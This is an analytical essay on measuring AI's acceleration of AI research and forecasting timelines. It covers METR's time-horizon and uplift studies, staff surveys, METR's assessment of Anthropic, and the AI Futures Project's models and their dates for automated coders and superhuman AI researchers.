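The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR concedes most of this criticism. Its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Even when code passes every test, a maintainer may reject it because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or breaks the project's conventions.

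However, agents have completed some real tasks much longer than their measured horizons. Cotra pointed out that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. Either project would take a person weeks or months. METR reports a similar finding from the MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents rebuilt a 16,000-line program. All these projects had unusually precise specifications. An agent writing a compiler can test it on thousands of existing programs and learn within seconds whether it has made a mistake.

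The length of task AI can finish can be much shorter in ordinary work than on tidy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons on METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities instead of using METR's measurements, so the ratios include any error from that conversion. OpenAI also reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original set, according to Newsroom America.

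If the ratio of 33 is right and stays constant, real work would lag METR's trend by about five doublings, which is a year and a half at the November rate or three years at the old one. At the November rate, the date when AI can finish a work-year task would move from autumn 2028 to spring 2030. That correction is substantial, but it doesn't justify discarding the chart.

Naam argues that the ratio is not constant, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that continues, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the horizon on METR's tasks, and METR's chart is the wrong trend to extend. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and as the models improved, employees may have started giving them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. But figures from people using AI in their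 actual jobs are more direct evidence about automated research than another doubling on METR's tasks would be.

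## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's timed tasks measure what AI can do by itself. People have used controlled trials, staff surveys, counts of code and an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI already speeds up AI research. The results range from somewhat slower to twelve times faster, largely because the methods measure different things.

### Coding, labour and progress

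Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programming. Labour uplift is the factor by which it speeds up all of a researcher's work, including reading, planning, meetings and working out what a result means. The pace of progress is how fast the models improve, which depends on computing power as well as people.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster. The same week's work now takes 22.5 hours, so an eightfold coding uplift produces a labour uplift of about 1.8x. The pace of progress rises by less than that, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

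*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a useful test for labour uplift. A company has a 4x uplift if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who do everything, meetings included, at four times normal speed. Probably few people who report a 4x speed-up in a survey have made this comparison.

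### Two trials with experienced developers

The cleanest measurement of AI's effect on coding speed comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and the researchers randomly decided for each of the 246 tasks whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

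Earlier studies of real work counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, both of which AI can increase without getting more done. In this study, the programmers fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting a job in two could not improve the result.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish the tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

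This result is not a general measure of how useful AI was in early 2025. The programmers knew their code extremely well, the projects were large and had strict standards, and only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say that AI may be useful in many other settings. The lasting finding is the gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect people believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect, since most later estimates of uplift rely on what people believe.

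METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.2x |
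| Late 2025, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also thinks both estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

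Leaving even a few tasks out of a study can hide a large speedup from AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, three of them take six minutes each and the other seven still take an hour. The total time falls from 10 hours to 7.3, an uplift of 1.4x. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the study, the measured uplift is 1.0x.

The first trial may have had a milder version of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes leaving out large open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

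Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It is now redesigning the study. Measuring the speedup will get harder as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

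### What staff report

Anthropic has asked its employees to estimate the coding uplift they get from AI, and their average estimate rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to spring 2026. By November, staff were informally reporting about 12x from the company's unreleased models (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

In April 2026 Anthropic said that the effect of AI on its overall progress was well short of a doubling, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. A 4x coding uplift can still leave the overall pace well below 2x. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's labour uplift was as high as 4x.

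Even an honest and careful answer to such a survey can mislead, because people usually think about speed when value matters more. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold speed-up on that task. But if the dashboard is worth only an hour of the researcher's time, the research is no further along than it would have been without AI.

METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three questions about how much more valuable their work had become gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. On one of those questions, respondents also put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff overestimate the gain because they answer its surveys by thinking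 of the tasks they now do with AI, including building dashboards.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the trials, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

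Surveys can also err in the other direction. In May 2026 METR criticised another of Anthropic's surveys, which the company had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

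Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to help rule out a dangerous level of capability. Five people at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant. It did not follow up with people who had given the reassuring answer. METR agreed that the model could not automate research, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so.

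No single discount applies to what employees say, because the likely bias depends on the question. Employees are prone to give high answers when asked about their own speed, but may give low ones when asked whether a model is dangerous enough to trigger new precautions.

### What eight times as much code implies

Counting output avoids relying on opinions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

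Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would mean for labour uplift. The calculation uses a Cobb–Douglas function, the formula economists most often use for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If *β* is one half and AI helps only with coding, then eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. This is more than the 1.8x in the example of the 40-hour week because researchers who can code faster write more code than before, and some of the extra code is useful.

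The formula assumes that code can partly stand in for other work. Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well it does so, staying between 2.75x and 2.91x across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, a much smaller speed-up would explain the extra lines, because researchers would spend most of their day coding.

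The value of the lines matters more. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote more code per task when they could use AI. Kwa's very uncertain estimate is 1.8 times as much, and correcting for that leaves 4.4 times as much useful code. If AI also helps least with the code that matters most, labour uplift falls to about 2x. But AI probably helps with some work besides coding, which would raise the figure. Kwa's overall estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x, and others at METR disagree with it.

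Kwa converts labour uplift into an overall research speedup using another Cobb–Douglas formula, from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With these weights, a labour uplift of 2.8x makes research about 1.8x as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes a labour uplift of about 3.5x.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment that focused instead on measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It treated AI's contribution to that improvement as a second question.

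Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models.

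METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so it leaves out much of what makes research hard.

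METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

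Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that the full case is stronger than the public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI repeatedly improving itself.) That may be right, but the hidden evidence is unlikely to be conclusive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

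Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the speedup might already have passed two. Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference matters because a doubling is one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that July's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

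### Is it 1.9 or 1.4?

The figure of 1.9 is based only on Anthropic's models. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4. METR offers two interpretations of the difference.

One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. In that case, part of the recent rise only corrects the earlier underestimate, and the true acceleration is closer to 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then overstate their models' ability, so a trend that includes them would be a worse guide to real ability, and the 1.9 figure would be more reliable. Bot Mutiny does not report METR choosing between these explanations.

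Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that discussed METR's assessment soon after it appeared. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores showed no such change then, but they sped up in a very similar way in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same improvement in training, made a year later.

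This would also help explain the gap. A trend that covers all developers already includes OpenAI's speed-up before October 2025, so what came afterwards looks less dramatic.

METR's account is compatible with part of this, since METR allows that causes other than AI helped start the acceleration. The disagreement is over what has kept it going. A better training method should raise the pace of progress once, after which the pace stays level or falls as the easy gains run out, whereas help from AI should raise it further with each better model. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores since the break as rising in a roughly straight line, which fits a one-off change slightly better, but the data are sparse and cover only a year. METR saw internal figures on reinforcement learning and still put AI's share at about 80%. That is a fair reason to lean towards METR's view, though it would be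 a much stronger one if others could read the argument.

Including unreleased internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that reading harder to maintain. Well-informed outsiders had expected much less acceleration; Greenblatt, for example, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

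### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, since they are only one of the things progress depends on. Cotra's estimate is roughly tenfold. The argument is easiest to follow with round numbers:

1. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and training compute and better algorithms each supply half of that, or a factor of 3.2.
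2. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years into one, which is growth of 100-fold. Training compute still grows only 3.2-fold, because AI has not made chips arrive any sooner. Algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 32, which is three normal years' worth. They must therefore improve three times as fast.
3. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, a Cobb–Douglas function makes the speed of improvement proportional to the square root of each. With no extra experiment compute, going three times as fast takes nine times the labour.
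4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour as time goes on. After several months, nine has become ten or more.

Cotra's own range is wider. Allowing for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra then settles on "maybe" 10x the labour to account for the easy ideas having gone.

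The tenfold figure refers to speed. Cotra compares it to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, since they would duplicate each other's work and spend much of their time coordinating.

Only the starting point of this argument is measured, and even there AI's share is METR's guess. The first step is a well-supported assumption. Epoch AI has measured growth of threefold a year for algorithms and 3.6-fold for training compute. At those rates, algorithms supply 46% of progress and would have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double the overall pace. The argument also assumes that the capability index is an even scale, on which gaining twice as many points a year means effective compute is multiplying twice as fast. This second assumption is harder to check.

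The equal weights in the third step have the least evidence behind them, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Weight of labour in finding algorithms | Labour needed to go twice as fast | Labour needed to go three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7x | 15.6x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 9x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's weight) | 3.5x | 7.4x |
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.8x |

The Cobb–Douglas form assumes that extra labour always helps at least a little. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, no amount of labour could make up for a shortage of them.

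METR's uncertainty matters just as much. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7, roughly 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. That estimate led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. The next table applies the same 80% to three of METR's figures, then follows Cotra's method with equal weights and without accounting for easy ideas running out.

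| Measured pace | Pace due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x | 1.7x | 2.4x | 6x |
| 2.8x | 2.4x | 3.9x | 15x |

Choosing 1.9 instead of 1.4 when measuring test scores raises the estimated speedup of a company's researchers from less than 3x to 6x. The result at 1.4 is close to the 2.5x that Kwa derived from code output in the spring.

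Cotra notes that 10x agrees surprisingly well with the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is some evidence for both figures, because one comes from test scores and the other from people's experience. But informal figures like 12x have proved too high before. In METR's survey, the gain in value was between a half and two-thirds of the gain in speed. If the same applies at Anthropic, 12x in speed would be 6x to 8x in value, which fits the middle row of the table better than it fits Cotra's estimate. Even then, labour uplift would have more than doubled since Kwa's estimate for the spring.

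## Modelling how automated research speeds up further progress

An estimate of uplift describes how much AI helps now. To turn it into a date, a forecaster also has to know how fast uplift is growing and how large it will be once AI can do the work alone. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made extrapolating uplift its preferred way of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. It combines this forecast with a larger model in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

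### Three numbers and a date

The simplest version needs only three numbers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's estimates of them:

- AI makes coding at the leading companies 2x as fast.
- The part of uplift above 1x doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x.

An uplift of 1x means that AI is no help, so AI's contribution is the excess over 1. That excess was 1 in August 2026 and has to reach 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, it would reach 19 after 21 months, in May 2028.

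The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.6 months | 4.2 | late 2027 |
| The excess doubles every 8 months | 4.2 | mid-2029 |
| Uplift in August was 1.2x | 6.6 | spring 2029 |
| Uplift in August was 4x | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |
| An automated coder corresponds to 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

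The starting figure of 2x is a compromise. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lower result from METR's second trial, as roughly the minimum. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April is at the upper end. Kokotajlo also considers a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was speeding up all research labour, not only coding, by 1.7x.

The doubling time comes from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump reflects a single model, Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt both suspect that growth is slower. Exaggeration by staff matters less here than for the level of uplift. If employees always claim three times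 their real gain, the number of doublings stays the same, so the estimate is biased only if the exaggeration has been growing.

The full AI Futures Model implies that an automated coder corresponds to 32x. The simple version uses 20x because an AI can replace the engineers even if it is less efficient than they are at some coding tasks.

### The feedback loop

The three-number model keeps the doubling time constant, although automating research ought to shorten it. In the full model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, the rate of progress comes out of a loop:

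1. AI does part of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments sooner.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company runs. Research taste determines how much it learns from each.
3. The experiments lead to better algorithms. Multiplied by a growing amount of training compute, these give the effective compute of the next model.
4. The next model can do more of the coding and has better research taste, and the loop starts again.

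The forecasters run the loop many times, drawing the inputs from probability distributions. The spread of dates across the runs is the model's forecast.

The December version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue. Revenue at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so a forecaster can guess what a company with an automated coder would earn and convert that to a capability score. Revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. Time horizons are the best measured of the three, but the group gives coding uplift the most weight because the level that corresponds to an automated coder is easier to guess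 for uplift than for time horizons or revenue.

In the full model, the excess uplift grows faster as full automation approaches. The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that crosses 100% and levels off at about 105%. The choice of 105% looks arbitrary, but the limit has to be above 100%, because if the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always have some coding left to do.

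Research taste comes after coding. In the August inputs, the best researchers learn about four times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher. AI's taste improves by roughly two to three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, depending on the forecaster. The best researcher in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. At three standard deviations a year, an AI with median taste would match that person after about a year at the 2025 pace, or six months at twice that pace.

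Once AI has replaced the human researchers, better AI speeds up research by choosing better experiments, but each further improvement is harder to find. Suppose AI takes six months to double in capability, each doubling makes its research twice as productive, and each successive doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. The second doubling then takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so in practice AI would soon reach whatever limits there are. If each doubling instead makes research 1.5 times as productive and the next needs twice as much research, successive doublings take six, eight and nearly eleven months, and progress keeps slowing unless the company gets more chips. Faster coding makes little difference by this stage, because compute for experiments is already the constraint.

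In December Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The August revision made the fastest cases less likely by accounting for training time, since a new algorithm doesn't help until a company has trained a model with it.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, models only this last stage, and uses trends in algorithmic efficiency rather than research taste. It predicts a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI passes top humans across broad areas of science and engineering. This is more than sceptics expect, but less than the extremely rapid, sustained growth that others expect. Davidson and Houlden concede that their results depend heavily on guesswork. Kokotajlo likewise trusts the AI Futures Model less on what happens after automation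 than on when automation arrives.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The group's scenario drew on an earlier model from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a stricter milestone than the automated coder. To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

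Their first method extended METR's time horizons. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, and Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, which is 16.3 doublings away. At the assumed 4.5 months each, those doublings would take until 2031. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which moves the date up to 2028, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer, which moves it back to 2039. If doublings kept getting 10% shorter, the horizon would become infinite 45 months after March 2025, so requiring a thousand years instead of ten would barely change the date.

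For the second method, they started from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and expected AI to match the best people on it in about 2026. They then estimated how long AI would take to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. One gap was working without outside feedback, such as ready-made tests. Jurkovic estimated that closing it would take three months at the 2024 pace of progress, while Lifland estimated six months and professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch estimated 18 months.

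| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Closing the gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The scenario used 2027 because it was among the most likely single years, although none of the overall medians was 2027. In a forecast with a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median.

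The model also contained a bug. AI's speed-up of progress was meant to rise gradually on the way to the superhuman coder, with the excess over 1 growing exponentially. Halfway through a rise from 1.1x to 8.5x, the speed-up should have been 1.87x. The code applied exponential growth to the whole speed-up instead of the excess, which gave 3.06x. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug changed the median by about nine months.

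The AI Futures Project pushed its dates for full coding automation back by three to five years when it replaced this model in December 2025. The new model gave much smaller speed-ups before coding was fully automated. The forecast changed mainly because the forecasters had corrected how they modelled those early speed-ups, and less because of new evidence about AI.

### A model with eight inputs

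The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see which of them drive the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026 after about 15 hours' work, has eight. Its main equation gives the rate at which software improves:

rate of improvement = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, *S* is the efficiency of the software so far, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% each gets a hundred times as much. The exponent *α* is small because each added researcher contributes less than the last. If it is 0.25, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 3.2 times as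 fast. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

A second equation makes *f* rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI does about 37% of research tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes roughly a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. If software improves fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and AI reaches 99% in September 2031. In the full calculation, automation speeds up this growth, while ideas becoming harder to find and slower growth in chips and staff slow it, and the median date is 2032.

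Kwa deliberately chose several assumptions that delay the date: AI never automates the last fraction of research, it gains nothing from superhuman research taste, and its progress doesn't accelerate unless the resources going into research do. Even so, most runs produced at least 300 times as much research output by 2035. Dates after 2036 occurred only when automation was slow and new ideas quickly became harder to find. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

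This is useful support for the AI Futures Model because it shows that the forecast does not depend on the more exotic parts. The support is not independent, though, since Kwa began from the same model and took the input ranges largely from other timelines models and from asking around. Kwa also could not test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### From 2032 to 2027 in eleven months

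The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The first three rows below give medians for the automated coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | smaller early speed-ups in the new model |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | new methods based on uplift and revenue |
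| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | the same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In April the AI Futures Project adopted METR's revised task set, added results for newer models and shortened its estimate of the doubling time. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one year. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate of one doubling every four months. So perhaps a third of the shift in his forecast came from a changed opinion about the target rather than from faster measured progress.

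Lifland and colleagues described the August change as small and said they had become somewhat more confident. Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, had a median of January 2029. The three ways of dating the automated coder gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, although Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all the inputs came from one person with one general view of AI progress. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's result before settling on uplift inputs.

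Kokotajlo made one further small adjustment. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%, which would mean the automated coder arrives in mid-2027.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues announced that all the group's forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved even more, probably by at least two years, since Lifland's August median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was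 January 2030.

### The methods behind the November forecast

Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
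| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's assessment | February 2027 |

The first method gives the later date when it allows for uncertainty about the inputs. The fourth method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. Cotra similarly calculated that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

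For the last method, the group ran the full model with the August inputs, discarded every simulation that did not match its estimate of a 1.7x speed-up from AI in November, and looked at when the remaining ones reached a superhuman AI researcher. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. By the earlier arithmetic, matching the best researchers would then take about seven months at 1.7 times the old pace, or until April 2027. The surviving runs reach that level about two months sooner, with the pace still rising. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2x in May makes the dates later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the rise in most runs that match only the November estimate.

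Few simulations survive this filter. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace by 1.7 or more in November. A 4% event is not very strange by itself, but a model that gave so little probability to what happened three months later may be structurally wrong. Filtering can't fix that, because it only keeps the runs that reached the right number, whether or not they did so for the right reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and tried changing both the inputs and the equations, but came to no firm conclusion.

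The agreement among the other methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them extend either the capability scores in METR's assessment or what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work. If Anthropic turns out to be unusual, or its recent gains came from a one-off improvement in training, most of the dates in the table would be too early.

### How much rests on judgement

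In 2025, the pseudonymous writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the best-known attack on the group's methods. It objected to *AI 2027* being presented as the product of rigorous modelling. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, though not titotal's general view of how to forecast, and revised the model in May 2025. The medians from Lifland's two methods moved from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

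Kwa found a similar weakness in the replacement, the AI Futures Model. One of its inputs sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR, changing that input alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The available data cannot determine the input's value, because a modest curve in the trend is almost impossible to detect over the few years measured so far. In August, Lifland and colleagues called this kind of disagreement one of the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, and gave it as a reason for using uplift instead. The predicted date is much less sensitive to a curve in the uplift trend, but the change replaces a quantity that METR measures with one based largely on what employees say.

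The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues that everyone who forecasts AI relies on intuition, and that a model at least lets other people see and change the guesses. Readers can enter their own values on the group's website. This is a good reason to build the model, but less of a reason to trust a particular date, especially as the forecasters adjust the output by judgement afterwards. In December Lifland moved the model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. In August Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

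*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions the size of the speed-ups. Amdahl's law is a rule in computing that speeding up part of a job helps only until the remaining part takes up most of the time. A reply in the comments argued that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed, would surely make progress in pure mathematics more than a thousand times faster, because together they could do every task in the field. That argument works for an AI that can do everything a researcher does. It applies much less to the period before that, when people still do the remaining tasks, and the date of the superhuman AI researcher depends on how fast progress goes in that period.

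### Objections to the November forecast

Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Their forecast is therefore subject to the same doubt about how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. Outsiders cannot resolve that doubt because Anthropic redacted METR's reasoning.

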